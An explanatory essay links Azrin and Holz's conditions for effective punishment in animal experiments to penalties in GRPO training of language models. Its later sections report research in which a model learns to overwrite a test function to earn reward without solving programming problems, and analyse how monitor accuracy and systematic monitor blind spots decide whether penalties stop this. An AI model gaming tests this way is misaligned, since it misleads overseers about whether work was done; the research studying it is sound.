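# When Punishment Suppresses Behavior: The Conditions Azrin and Holz Identified and Their Counterparts in Language Model Training

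## Punishment as a laboratory procedure and the conditions Azrin and Holz listed

In the psychology of learning, punishment is a consequence of a response that makes the response less frequent. The term does not imply blame or retribution. The consequence need not hurt, and even a beating is not punishment if the behavior continues unchanged. *Concerns About ABA-Based Intervention*, an evaluation of objections to therapy based on applied behavior analysis, gives the example of a driver who takes up two parking spaces and hears a passerby call it inconsiderate. If the driver takes up two spaces less often afterwards, the remark was probably punishment.

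Most of what psychologists know about punishment comes from experiments on pigeons and rats. In 1966 Nathan Azrin and William Holz of Anna State Hospital in Illinois reviewed those experiments in "Punishment", a 68-page chapter in the handbook *Operant Behavior*. They ended it with a list of the circumstances in which punishment reduces behavior most. Developers of language models now face a problem that looks similar, because they train the models partly by scoring outputs and making the badly scored ones less likely. Whether the conditions worked out on pigeons have any counterpart in this training depends on what the pigeon experiments measured.

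### The standard experiment

Azrin and Holz's work belongs to operant psychology, the study of how behavior changes with its consequences. The usual subject is a hungry pigeon in a small chamber with a lit disk to peck, or a rat with a lever to press. Some pecks bring food, which makes pecking more frequent. Psychologists call a consequence that makes a behavior more frequent reinforcement.

Experimenters seldom reward every peck. A schedule is the rule that determines which responses earn food. On a fixed-ratio schedule of 50, every fiftieth peck earns food. On a fixed-interval schedule of four minutes, the first peck after four minutes earns food and earlier pecks earn nothing. A variable-interval schedule is the same except that the wait varies unpredictably around an average. Punishment researchers often use it as a baseline because pigeons on it peck at a very even rate. A bird that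 slows down somewhat also still collects nearly all its food, so the effect of the shock is not confused with the effect of losing food.

Once the pecking rate is steady from day to day, the experimenter leaves the food schedule running and adds a brief shock after each peck. If the shock reduces pecking, it is a punisher. The reduction is called suppression, and the experimenter measures it as a percentage of the earlier rate. A bird that goes from 60 pecks a minute to 15 shows 75 percent suppression. The rate may rise again while the shocks continue or after they end, and psychologists call both kinds of rise recovery.

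Pecking also falls if the experimenter stops the food, a procedure called extinction. Experiments on punishment differ in whether they combine it with extinction. Church (1963), in *The Varied Effects of Punishment on Behavior*, distinguished four arrangements: food without shock, food with shock, shock without food, and neither. Azrin and Holz relied heavily on experiments that used food with shock, whereas some of the most influential earlier results came from shock without food.

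Even with the food running, a lower rate does not prove that the animal has learned anything about its own behavior. Shocks also make a rat afraid of the chamber, and a frightened rat presses less whatever brought the shocks on. Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel, Killcross and McNally (2018), in *Behavioral and neurobiological mechanisms of punishment*, express the difference in conditional probabilities. Pressing meets with punishment when

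p(shock | press) > p(shock | no press).

If shock is equally likely whether or not the rat responds, the rat can learn only which places and signals go with shock. To check whether fear or punishment is reducing a response, an experimenter can give the rat two levers that both earn food and deliver shock only for presses on one of them. Fear reduces pressing on both levers, whereas punishment reduces it only on the lever that brings shock.

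When the inequality is reversed, pressing prevents the shock and the rat presses more. This is negative reinforcement, which people often confuse with punishment because both involve something unpleasant. "Negative" refers to the removal or omission of the event, and "reinforcement" means that the response becomes more frequent. Solomon illustrates the contrast with a six-foot alley in *Punishment*, the text of a 1963 address. If the floor of the start box and the alley is electrified and the goal box is safe, a rat quickly learns to run to the goal. If a hungry rat already runs to the goal for food, and the experimenter then removes the food and electrifies the alley and the goal box, the rat soon stays in the start box. In the first case, the experimenter has specified what the rat must do and left open what it must not do. In the second, the experimenter has specified only the forbidden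 act, and the rat can avoid the shock by doing anything that keeps it out of the alley.

### Why psychologists doubted that punishment works

Edward Thorndike's law of effect was the starting point for most later theories of reward. In 1913 he held that a satisfying outcome strengthens the connection between a situation and a response and that an annoying one weakens it. By 1932 he had dropped the second claim. In a typical experiment of his, people guessed the meaning of an unfamiliar word from several choices and heard "right" or "wrong". Hearing "right" made them more likely to repeat the choice, but hearing "wrong" had very little effect. Church quotes Thorndike as writing that punishing a connection "weakened it little or not at all".

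B. F. Skinner reached a similar conclusion from experiments with rats in *The Behavior of Organisms* (1938). He trained rats to press a lever for food and then stopped the food. For the first ten minutes without food, the lever also slapped the paws of some rats each time they pressed it. These rats pressed much less while the slaps lasted, but by the end of the second day they had pressed about as often in total as the rats that got no slaps. Skinner thought of a trained response as a stock of presses that extinction gradually uses up, and the slaps seemed to have postponed presses without removing any from the stock.

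William Estes, a student of Skinner's, suspected that the punishers had been too weak. He later noted in *Outline of a Theory of Punishment* (1967) that Thorndike had usually punished people by telling them they were wrong, and that Skinner's punisher was also very mild. In a series of rat experiments published in 1944, Estes used electric shocks instead, which reliably suppressed lever pressing. Stronger shocks and longer periods of punishment suppressed it more, and for longer.

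What troubled Estes was the recovery. In one experiment, rats worked for food on a four-minute fixed-interval schedule, some for one hour and some for five. The food then stopped. For the next forty minutes each press by the rats in two of the groups brought a shock, while a control group went through plain extinction. All the rats then had an hour of plain extinction on each of four days. If shock had weakened the response in the way extinction does, only faster, the shocked rats should have gone on declining from a lower level. Instead their pressing rose again. The one-hour group caught up with the controls, and the five-hour group went past them. (The controls had only one hour of training themselves, so the excess in the five-hour group may owe as much to the longer training as to any rebound.)

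Estes concluded that much of the effect came from fear of the lever and its surroundings, and tested this in two experiments. In the first, shocks came about every thirty seconds but never during or just after a press. These shocks also suppressed pressing, over much the same course as shocks given for pressing. In the second, rats that had received ten minutes of shocks for pressing spent two hours in the chamber with the lever removed, so that their fear of the place could fade. When the lever was returned, their pressing recovered far faster than that of rats that had not spent this time in the chamber.

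Many psychologists concluded from this work that punishment suppresses a response for a while without weakening it. But Estes acknowledged in 1944 that the fear account had trouble with cases in his own results where long and severe punishment delayed recovery indefinitely. The food had also stopped just as the shocks began. Azrin and Holz suggested that the shock might therefore have served as a discriminative stimulus, a cue to which consequences are in force, in this case the absence of food. On that reading, pressing returned because the cue for "no food" had gone. *Aversive control versus stimulus control by punishment* presents this reading alongside the traditional one. Later experimenters tested the idea directly.

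### What Azrin and Holz brought to the question

Azrin and Holz could draw on a decade of experiments with much tighter control. A rat on an electrified grid can often reduce the current by changing how it stands or by using its fur as insulation. Azrin instead shocked pigeons through implanted electrodes, so that each bird received the same current however it stood. With a steady baseline pecking rate and a shock of known size, an experimenter could change one thing at a time, such as the delay before the shock or the number of pecks per shock, and see how the same bird's pecking rate changed.

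Holz and Azrin had also compared punishment with other ways of stopping a response, in *A Comparison of Several Procedures for Eliminating Behavior* (1963). Changing the stimuli in a pigeon's chamber reduced its pecking at once, but the effect wore off. Extinction lasted but took time to work. Satiation, feeding the bird until it was no longer hungry, worked quickly and kept working while the bird was full, though some pecking remained. Only intense shock acted at once, lasted, and stopped the pecking completely. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that punishment is inherently weak or temporary, although a faint shock would have produced a different result.

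Other reviewers were also concluding that whether punishment works depends on the conditions. Solomon noted that with rats, cats and dogs, an experimenter could produce anything from arousal to complete suppression without recovery by raising the shock current from about 0.1 to 4 milliamperes. Solomon wrote that psychologists who declared punishment typically effective or typically ineffective were oversimplifying "irresponsibly". Azrin and Holz organized their chapter around the conditions under which punishment works.

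### Two definitions of punishment

Azrin and Holz defined punishment as a reduction in the future probability of a response that results from delivering a stimulus immediately after that response. The stimulus is called a punishing stimulus, or punisher. Like the operant definition of reinforcement, this definition is based on the effect on behavior. Read strictly, it also requires immediate delivery, which is one of the conditions that favor suppression, although Azrin and Holz also reviewed experiments with delayed shock. Most later writers in this tradition still define punishment by its effect but are less strict about the timing.

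Church used the rival definition, under which punishment is a procedure that makes a noxious stimulus contingent on a response, whether or not the response declines. This definition requires an independent way to tell which stimuli are noxious. Solomon proposed that a stimulus is noxious if its removal or omission will teach an animal new escape or avoidance responses, and if the animal would refuse it given the choice. Church saw no logical reason to prefer escape over suppression as the test, but gave the practical reason that escape learning was the more dependable result. Church also conceded that very few experimenters had checked whether animals would learn to escape the punishers they used. Azrin's pigeons, for example, had received shocks lasting less than a tenth of a second, and it is doubtful that a pigeon could learn to escape something so brief.

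The choice of definition determines whether punishment can be said to fail. Under the procedural definition, punishment can fail to suppress a response or even strengthen it. Several experimenters observed such strengthening in rats that first learned to run to get away from shock and then received shock for running. Under the definition by effect, the shock in these experiments was not a punisher. Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel and colleagues also define punishment by its effect when they write that an event too weak to suppress behavior cannot count as a punisher.

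Defining punishment by its effect is circular when the definition is used to explain a single case: the shock reduced pecking because it was a punisher, and it was a punisher because it reduced pecking. The definition becomes useful when the same event also suppresses other responses, or when suppression varies systematically with the event's delay, frequency and strength, because those results could have turned out otherwise. Church's procedural usage has the advantage of keeping failures in view, since a procedure that doesn't reduce responding is still called punishment. Anyone who defines punishment by effect has to take care to report the attempts that didn't reduce responding.

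A second advantage of defining punishment by its effect is that the definition doesn't depend on a theory of how suppression happens. According to one popular theory, the animal stops pressing because it has learned to do something else that relieves its fear. Dunham (1971) found no direct evidence for either of two claims in such theories, that an alternative behavior develops during punishment and that this behavior causes the decline. Estes had already dropped the competing response from the core of the theory by 1967, and proposed instead that pain and the cues for it inhibit the hunger that supports pressing. If punishment meant "making an animal afraid" or "teaching it to avoid", each change of theory would change which experiments counted. Because the definition by effect mentions only a response, a consequence and a lower rate, it also applies to a learner that may feel nothing.

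Words for the strength of a punisher can refer to the stimulus or to its effect. Meier's course slides on learning, *Variables Related to Punishment Administration*, use "intensity" for the physical size of the stimulus and "severity" for how much it suppresses behavior, so a very intense stimulus with little effect is a mild punisher.

### The recommendations

Azrin and Holz closed the chapter with fourteen recommendations for making punishment as effective as possible. They numbered them in one series. Grouped by the condition they concern, and in paraphrase, they come to this:

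| Condition | What Azrin and Holz recommend |
|---|---|
| Timing | Deliver the punisher immediately after the response. |
| Frequency | Punish as often as possible, ideally after every response. |
| Strength and duration | Make the punisher as intense as possible. Introduce it at full intensity instead of building up to it. Avoid long periods of punishment, especially with mild punishers, because the response may recover. |
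| Motivation and alternatives | Reduce the learner's motivation to make the response. Reinforce the punished response less often. Provide an unpunished response that earns the same reinforcement or more. If there is none, give access to a different situation where the same reinforcement comes without punishment. |
| Signals | Take care that the punisher does not become associated with reinforcement. Make it a signal that reinforcement has stopped. |
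| Delivery and substitutes | Leave no unintended way to escape the punisher. If the punisher itself cannot follow the response, use a stimulus previously paired with it. If physical punishment is ruled out, withdraw reinforcement instead, through a period with less of it (time-out) or a loss of something like tokens (response cost). |

Later textbooks and lecture notes merge or split these conditions, so their counts differ. The last two entries in the table are fallback methods and do not make a given punisher more effective.

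Six of the fourteen conditions concern the reward: how much the learner wants it, how often the punished response earns it, where else it is available, and what the punisher indicates about it. In the standard experiment, food draws the bird to the disk and shock drives it away, so the rate of pecking depends on both. The same shock can therefore suppress pecking strongly or weakly, depending on the food.

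The list omits how the learner acquired the response. Estes held that resistance to punishment grows with the amount of training when reinforcement has been intermittent, but Solomon cites experiments in which extra training made punishment more effective. Some studies in which every response earned a reward had found no effect of training, and Estes suspected that the schedule explained the difference. Nobody had settled the question by the time the 1966 chapter appeared.

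Azrin and Holz recommended ways to get the most suppression from punishment, but they did not present these as a case for using it. According to *Shock as Punishment in a Picture-Naming Task With Retarded Children* (1971), they saw the main drawbacks as social. Punishment may drive the learner to avoid the person who delivers it, or to attack that person or others nearby.

### People and milder punishers

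The 1971 paper is an early attempt to apply the advice to people. Its subjects were two children with severe intellectual disabilities, aged five and six, living in a hospital in Winnipeg. The experimenter taught them to name pictures and gave tokens for correct answers. In half of each session, the experimenter responded to a wrong answer or five seconds of inattention with a "no" and a shock to the calf. In the other half, the experimenter said "no" to errors and ignored inattention. Over 18 sessions, the children learned words considerably faster with the shock. The other gains were small. Shock reduced one child's inattention by about 128 seconds in a 20-minute period and the other's by about 37, and the paper doubts that this would justify the procedure for every child. Critics from the autism rights movement, whose objections *Concerns About ABA-Based Intervention* addresses, regard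 such uses of punishment as inhumane.

The shocks measured 9 to 15 milliamperes, well above the 4 at the top of Solomon's range for animals. Yet one child often winced, the other sometimes hit the table, and a slap on the hand upset both far more. The shocks lasted only about a fortieth of a second, which must partly explain these mild reactions. A shock's current evidently means little outside the apparatus and species for which it was measured.

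In 2002, Dorothea Lerman and Christina Vorndran reviewed the research on punishment for clinicians who treat severe behavior disorders, in *On the Status of Knowledge for Using Punishment*. They observed that most of the basic findings came from experiments that used shock, often intense, on laboratory animals. Clinicians mostly work with people and use much milder events, such as reprimands, brief time-outs or the loss of tokens, and applied researchers had tested few of the conditions directly. Lerman and Vorndran still treated the laboratory results as the best available guide to what might matter, but did not think them sufficient for a dependable clinical technology. They called for more research, particularly on how to make the less intrusive procedures work and how to withdraw punishment without losing its effect.

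## What a penalty does in language model training

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software that runs it picks one at random in proportion to those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore produce many answers, some common and some rare. Researchers call the model a policy when they treat it as a set of probabilities over possible outputs. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts.

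The pigeon experiments measured behavior in pecks per minute. A model answers only when prompted, so the nearest equivalent is the share of its answers that show the behavior, such as the share of its programs that contain a trick to get past the tests. A penalty suppresses the trick if it lowers that share.

### One training step

Developers can change these shares with reinforcement learning, in which scores on the model's own outputs determine how its weights change. A widely used version is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, divide a GRPO step into four parts:

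1. The model answers the same prompt several times. Each complete answer is a rollout, and the rollouts for one prompt form a group.
2. A program or another model gives each rollout a number, its reward.
3. The training software compares each reward with the others in the group. The result is the rollout's advantage.
4. The software adjusts the weights so that rollouts with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The larger the advantage, the larger the adjustment.

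The formula for the advantage is

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation,

where the standard deviation measures how widely the group's rewards are spread. GRPO also has restraints that keep the model close to earlier versions of itself, but the advantages set the direction of the change.

GRPO replaced a method that needed a second model, about as large as the first, to estimate how well the first would normally do. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves a lot of memory and computation. The Chinese company DeepSeek then used it on a large scale in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Each training step used 32 questions with 16 rollouts each, and the rewards depended only on whether the answer was right and in the required format. Over 10,400 steps, the model's single-attempt accuracy on problems from a US mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

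A penalty is a negative number added to the reward in the second part of the step. Suppose a model attempts a programming problem sixteen times. Each program earns 3.5 if it passes the tests and 0.5 if it fails them. Four attempts solve the problem, eleven fail, and one passes the tests with a trick. If nothing detects the trick, it earns 3.5 like the correct solutions. The group mean is 1.44 and the trick has an advantage of +1.48, so the update makes it more likely.

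A monitor is a program or model that checks rollouts for bad behavior. If a monitor flags the trick and the software subtracts 3 from the trick's reward, it earns 0.5, the mean drops to 1.25, and the trick's advantage becomes −0.58. The advantage of the four correct solutions rises from +1.48 to +1.73, although their rewards have not changed.

The penalty affects training only through this comparison. If the other fifteen rollouts had all failed, the flagged trick would have earned the same score as they did, and every advantage would have been zero. Without the flag, the trick would have had an advantage of +3.87. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of scoring errors, notes that groups with identical scores contribute nothing to the update and are common even when the scoring is correct.

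For the same reason, a reward of zero has no special meaning in GRPO. Subtracting 3 from the reward of every flagged rollout gives exactly the same advantages as adding 3 to the reward of every unflagged one. A psychologist would count a shock for pecking and extra food for not pecking as two different procedures, but the corresponding penalty and bonus have the same effect in GRPO.

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, worked out how a reward of −1 for a wrong answer changes the probabilities of individual tokens. In their example, the model writes "6" where the right answer is "7". The update makes "6" less likely and moves the lost probability to other tokens, mostly those that were already likely. By "negative reinforcement" Zhu and colleagues mean making an output less likely, which psychologists call punishment.

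Rad and colleagues also calculated how fast the change goes in a simplified case where every output is either good or bad. If p is the probability of a bad output, it falls at a rate proportional to

p²(1 − p)² × (average advantage of good outputs − average advantage of bad outputs).

So the direction depends only on which kind of output scores better on average. Rad and colleagues compare this to natural selection, in which types with above-average fitness become more common. The speed also depends on p. It approaches zero as bad outputs become very rare, because training can only score what the model generates, just as an experimenter can only shock pecks that occur.

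### How a penalty differs from a shock

A penalty is a number that the training software uses to update the model's weights after the model has finished writing. The model does not receive this number as input, whereas a shock acts on the pigeon's body at the moment of delivery. The penalty's only effect is to make some outputs slightly less likely in the next version of the model. Whether or not language models can experience anything, the update would work the same way without pain or fear. It still fits Azrin and Holz's definition of punishment, because they define punishment by its effect on behavior.

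The weights also stay fixed while the model generates a batch of rollouts. A pigeon that gets a shock for one peck may hesitate before the next, but a model that produces the same trick forty times in a batch uses the same weights each time and can't change until the update. Shao and colleagues updated the model in *DeepSeekMath* once after each round of sampling. For *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek generated 8,192 outputs at a time, split them into 16 portions and used each portion for an update. The last update therefore applied to a model that had already changed fifteen times since it generated those outputs.

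A third difference is that Estes's rats pressed less even when the shocks did not depend on pressing, apparently out of fear, while GRPO has no obvious counterpart to this effect. If penalties fall equally often on tricks and on honest attempts, they lower the average reward for both by the same amount. This makes the updates noisier but does not steer the model away from the trick.

Finally, a developer can reload the original weights and train the same model again with a different penalty, or with the same penalty and the problems in a different order, whereas a psychologist cannot return a rat to its state before the first shock. The developer can therefore tell how much of a result was luck, which matters because training runs with identical settings often end differently.

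### A programming task with a loophole

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained one small open model, Qwen3-4B, in 670 separate runs for *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They gave most conditions ten runs, each with the training problems in a different order.

In Wong and colleagues' main task, the model writes Python programs for medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. They excluded problems the model already solved every time, which left 992 for training and 238 for testing. At the start, the model solved about 20 percent of them. The reward is 3.0 for passing all the tests plus 0.5 for compiling, so a correct program gets 3.5 and one that runs but gives wrong results gets 0.5. Each run lasts 400 steps, with 16 problems per step and 16 rollouts for each problem.

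The task has a deliberate flaw. The prompt contains the words "will be evaluated by calling a function called run_tests()", which refer to the solution. If the model's program defines its own function with that name, that function replaces the real one, and the model can earn the full reward of 3.5 without solving the problem. Some of the model's replacement functions returned immediately. Others printed the results without checking them, or checked them against wrong answers that matched the program's output.

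Reward hacking is when a model earns reward through a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Wong and colleagues apply the term only to rollouts that replace the test function and would fail the real tests. "Cheating" here means the same thing and doesn't imply intent. Wong and colleagues count a whole run as reward hacking if cheats outnumber correct answers, or if the answers degenerate until fewer than about 6 percent are correct.

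In an earlier version of the task, from December 2025, Wong, Engels and Nanda found that Qwen3-4B cheated or tried to cheat in only 0.09 percent of its answers before training. At that rate, a batch of 256 rollouts would contain an attempt about once in every four steps. The model still found the loophole within 80 to 100 steps. After 200 steps without any measure against cheating, it cheated in about 79 percent of its test answers. In another 14 percent, it solved the problem correctly but replaced the test function anyway. When they trained it on the same problems without the loophole, it cheated in about 0 percent. In the 2026 version, all ten runs without a monitor ended in reward hacking.

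The way advantages are calculated helps explain how such rare cheating could take over. When the model cheats successfully once on a problem it otherwise fails, that attempt gets an advantage of +3.87, far more than a correct solution gets on a problem the model often solves. Gupta and Joshi note more generally that GRPO makes whatever the scoring accepts more likely, including wrong answers accepted by mistake.

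To discourage cheating, Wong and colleagues checked every rollout with a monitor and subtracted a penalty when the monitor flagged it. The standard penalty was 3.0, the same size as the reward for passing the tests. Some monitors were larger language models that judged the program. Others were probes, which are small classifiers applied to the internal activity of the model in training. They also simulated monitors of a chosen accuracy by randomly flipping some of the true labels.

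### How large the penalty has to be

A monitor's detection rate, d, is the share of cheats it flags, and its false alarm rate, f, is the share of honest attempts it flags. These rates and the rewards determine how large a penalty must be for cheating to earn less than an honest attempt. Wong and colleagues compare, for a single case, what cheating and honest attempts earn. They do not give the general condition, but it follows from their reward values with a few lines of algebra.

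Let r be the reward for passing the tests, q the share of honest attempts that succeed, and L the size of the penalty. If a cheat always gets past the tests and every program compiles, the average rewards are

cheating: 0.5 + r − dL

trying: 0.5 + qr − fL.

The 0.5 appears in both and drops out. Cheating earns less when r − dL is smaller than qr − fL, which rearranges to L(d − f) > r(1 − q). As long as the monitor flags cheats more often than honest attempts, both sides can be divided by d − f:

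L > r(1 − q) / (d − f).

The numerator is how much more reward cheating earns than an honest attempt when there is no penalty. The denominator is how much more often the penalty falls on cheating than on an honest attempt.

In the case that Wong and colleagues discuss, the monitor is 90 percent accurate, so d = 0.9 and f = 0.1. The model solves about 35 percent of the problems when cheating breaks out, and the penalty is 3. Cheating then earns 0.5 + 3 − 2.7 = 0.8 on average, and trying earns 0.5 + 1.05 − 0.3 = 1.25. (They describe the false alarms as falling on correct attempts, but their figure of about 1.25 is right only if failed honest attempts get them too. Otherwise trying would earn about 1.45.) The break-even penalty is 1.95/0.8, or about 2.4, so a penalty of 3 is enough to make trying earn more than cheating.

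With less accurate monitors the result changes quickly. These figures all use r = 3 and q = 0.35:

| Monitor | d | f | Cheating earns (L = 3) | Trying earns (L = 3) | Break-even penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 3.50 | 1.55 | none |
| Perfect | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.55 | 1.95 |
| 90% accurate | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.80 | 1.25 | 2.44 |
| 70% accurate | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.40 | 0.65 | 4.88 |
| 50% accurate | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.05 | none |

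With a 70 percent accurate monitor, the break-even penalty doubles to about 4.9, and at a penalty of 3 cheating still earns a much higher average reward than not cheating. At 50 percent accuracy, the monitor does no better than chance, and no penalty is large enough because raising it lowers both averages equally.

Accuracy alone is not enough to calculate the threshold when a monitor makes one kind of error more often than the other. Before training, one of the language models that Wong and colleagues used as a judge was about 86 percent accurate on this task. It flagged 3.5 percent of honest answers but missed about a third of the cheats. Its break-even penalty is about 3.1, slightly more than the standard penalty of 3.

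Several of Azrin and Holz's conditions correspond to terms in the formula. The detection rate is the frequency of punishment, L is its strength, and r is the size of the reward for the punished response. The unpunished alternative is honest work, whose expected reward rises with q and falls with f. The break-even penalty is larger when the monitor misses more cheats and smaller when the model is better at the honest task. At the start of training, when the model solves only 20 percent of the problems, the break-even penalty for the 90 percent monitor is exactly 3.

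The formula has no term for delay. The software calculates the advantage after the rollout is complete, and in the basic version of GRPO from *DeepSeekMath*, every token in the rollout gets the same advantage. The formula also has no term for earlier penalties, because it describes a single moment in training.

Rad and colleagues also arrived at the quantity d − f, by studying scoring errors, where a checker sometimes rejects good answers and accepts bad ones. In their analysis, the model improves if the checker accepts good answers more often than bad ones, stays the same if the two rates are equal, and gets worse if the checker accepts bad answers more often. When they trained a model to write Python with deliberately corrupted scores, the direction of learning changed at the predicted point. In their setting, any positive difference is enough, given time. A penalty for cheating needs more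 than a positive difference, because it must first cancel the advantage of r(1 − q) that cheating starts with.

### Where the formula can mislead

q is an average over many problems, but GRPO compares each rollout only with others on the same problem. On a problem that the model never solves, q is zero and the break-even penalty for the 90 percent monitor rises to 3.75. With a penalty of 3, cheating still earns 0.8 and trying earns 0.2. Rollouts on such problems push the model toward cheating even when trying earns more across all problems. GRPO also divides by each group's standard deviation, which changes how much weight each problem carries. The formula is therefore a rough guide to which way training will drift.

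It also assumes that the monitor's errors fall at random, as they do in Wong and colleagues' simulated monitors. However, *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) reports that a rule-based checker's mistakes in scoring mathematics answers are correlated within a group of answers to the same problem, especially when the answers have a complicated form. A monitor with this weakness might catch every cheat on one problem and miss every cheat on another. Its average detection rate could look adequate even as the model learned to cheat from the second problem.

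Scoring errors that the model can learn to trigger are worse than random ones. Gupta and Joshi found that random errors mostly slow learning down. In one experiment they review, reversing the rewards on 40 percent of the questions lowered a model's final score on a mathematics test only from about 76 to 72 percent, although another model collapsed when 30 percent were reversed. In another experiment they review, Egashira and colleagues used a checker that consistently but wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". After training, the model solved 0.6 percent of the problems, compared with 85.6 percent with a sound checker. A similar flaw that worked only half the time did not have this effect.

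These experiments concern checkers that reward wrong answers, but the same reasoning applies to monitors that penalize cheating. If a monitor consistently misses one style of cheat, rollouts in that style keep their full reward, and each update makes them a larger share of all cheats. The detection rate therefore falls during training, which raises the break-even penalty while the actual penalty stays the same.

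## How soon the punisher follows the response

The break-even penalty does not depend on when the penalty arrives. But in animals, a shock right after a lever press suppresses pressing much more than the same shock half a minute later. Two explanations are plausible, and they have different consequences for language models.

### Shocks that come regardless of the response

In the extreme case, the shock doesn't depend on the response. Estes found in 1944 that rats pressed a lever about as little when shocks came regardless of pressing as when pressing caused them. Other experimenters then tested whether this dependence made any difference, and Church collected their results.

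Azrin (1956) trained pigeons to peck a disk for food. The disk's color alternated between orange and blue every two minutes, with food available under both colors but a shock only under orange. In one arrangement, the bird's first peck after a certain time produced the shock. In the other, the shock came at that time whatever the bird was doing. The birds pecked far less when the shock depended on a peck.

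Hunt and Brady (1955) exposed two groups of rats to a three-minute signal. During the signal, one group received a 1.5-milliampere shock for every press. The other group received two brief shocks as the signal ended, whether or not they had pressed. Both groups almost stopped pressing while the signal was on, so the pressing rate alone would have supported Estes. But the rats whose shocks did not depend on pressing crouched, froze and defecated. They also pressed less in sessions without the signal and took longer to recover after the shocks ended. The punished rats mostly started presses and broke them off.

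A strong enough shock stops both groups of animals from responding, so weak shocks show the difference between them better. Annau and Kamin (1961) found that a 0.28-milliampere shock suppressed lever pressing when it was used as a punisher, but was too weak to make animals stop pressing out of fear of a signal that came before it.

The difference between immediate and non-immediate punishment can also take time to appear. Moffitt (1982), in *Relevance to Delinquency/Deterrence of the Learning Theory Model of Punishment*, quotes a 1966 passage in which Azrin reports that immediate punishment reduced responding no more than non-immediate punishment during the first hour. After that, responding recovered under non-immediate punishment, often completely, but stayed low under immediate punishment. Estes had given the shocks unconnected to responses for only ten minutes, which was probably too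 short to show any difference.

None of these experimenters gave the two groups the same number of shocks at the same times. The usual way to do this is yoking, in which the experimenter pairs two rats and shocks both whenever one of them, the master, presses the lever. Church pointed out that yoking can produce a false result. Suppose that some rats stop pressing after three shocks and others after ten, whether or not the shocks follow presses. If the master is a ten-shock rat, it presses until it has produced ten shocks, and by then its partner has stopped too. If the master is a three-shock rat, it stops after three, no more shocks come, and a ten-shock partner keeps pressing indefinitely. More masters than partners would therefore stop, and the experimenter could wrongly conclude that shocks suppress pressing more when they follow presses.

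Gregory, Diefenbach and colleagues (2026), in *Brain Architecture of Punishment Learning*, avoided the problem by using each mouse as its own yoked control. Eight hungry mice were given two levers in turn, five minutes at a time, and both levers earned food on the same variable-interval schedule. On one lever, every eighth press also brought a half-second shock of 0.3 milliamperes. The equipment recorded the timing of these shocks and repeated it during the mouse's next five minutes with the other lever, whatever the mouse was doing. Each mouse therefore got the same shocks with both levers, but its presses caused them on only one.

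The mice pressed less on the lever that caused the shocks, and the gap between the levers widened within the first session and over three days. Their relative preference for the other lever stayed at or above its level before the shocks. Differences in toughness between mice cannot explain the gap, because each mouse was measured on both levers. The lever that caused the shocks came first in every pair, so the order may have contributed, but order alone would not easily produce a gap that grew from day to day.

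### How quickly the effect fades

If punishment depends on the connection between the response and the punisher, a delay that weakens this connection should make punishment less effective. Kamin (1959) first trained rats to run to the other half of a box within ten seconds of a signal to avoid a shock of 1.1 milliamperes. Once a rat had done this eleven times in a row, Kamin reversed the rule, so that running brought the shock and staying put was safe. The shock came 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 seconds after the run, depending on the group. The longer the delay, the more often the rats ran before they stopped. Yet even the rats with a 40-second delay stopped much sooner than rats that received no shocks. Kamin attributed this to a general emotional effect of shock, which would not depend on what the rat had just done.

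Camp, Raymond and Church (1967) found a similar gradient with rats that pressed a lever for food, using delays of up to 30 seconds. Cohen (1968) found that a shock of about 0.20 milliamperes was enough to suppress responding when it was immediate, but about 0.50 was needed when it came 7 to 28 seconds later. Nearly all of the increase came within the first seven seconds. This fits a later review by Church, which Moffitt cites for the conclusion that punishment loses effectiveness rapidly over the first five seconds. However, Church's 1963 article mentions one maze study that found a gradient and another that did not.

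More recent experimenters have let rats choose between a safe reward and a larger one that brings a shock. Liley, Gabriel and colleagues (2019), in *Sex Differences and Effects of Predictive Cues on Delayed Punishment Discounting*, offered ten male and ten female rats one lever that delivered a single food pellet and another that delivered three pellets and a shock of 0.35 milliamperes. The pellets came at once. The shock was immediate in the first block of trials and came later in each of the next four, and a final block had no shock. After at least 20 sessions at this shock strength, the rats chose the larger reward this often:

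| Delay before the shock | Males | Females |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 9% |
| 4 seconds | 29% | 24% |
| 8 seconds | 43% | 33% |
| 12 seconds | 61% | 36% |
| 16 seconds | 79% | 42% |
| No shock | 83% | 45% |

With a delay of 16 seconds, both sexes chose the larger reward almost as often as when it brought no shock, so the delay removed nearly all of the shock's deterrent effect. The females' low figures partly reflect three rats that avoided the lever completely, even in the block without shocks. Since the delays always increased over the session, some of the rise in choices of the larger reward might come from other changes, such as the rats getting used to the shocks.

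In *Delay of punishment highlights differential vulnerability to developing addiction-like behavior*, Solinas, Lardeux and colleagues (2024) measured how much shock 48 male rats would accept for sugar pellets. Each press earned a pellet and a shock, which came either immediately or after a delay. The current stayed at 0.45 milliamperes, but the shocks grew longer every two trials, from 0.05 to 0.71 seconds. If a rat paused for five minutes, the series started again from zero. With immediate shocks, the rats made about 22 presses a session and received a total charge of 0.97 millicoulombs, or about two seconds of shock. With a 12-second delay, they made about 51 presses and received 8.17 millicoulombs, or about 18 seconds of shock.

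Delaying the shock by three seconds made no significant difference across all 48 rats. But when Solinas and colleagues split the rats by how much immediate shock they tolerated, the more tolerant half took significantly more shock when it was delayed by three seconds, whereas the other half took more only at twelve. The delay at which punishment comes too late varies with the task and also between animals of the same strain in the same apparatus.

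### Delay or doubt about the cause

One explanation for the weaker effect of delayed punishment is that the learner gives less weight to a later shock, just as people often prefer a smaller payment now to a larger one later. Another is that the learner cannot tell which action led to the shock. If the shock comes ten seconds after a lever press, a rat may eat, groom and explore in between, and each of these is closer in time to the shock than the press is.

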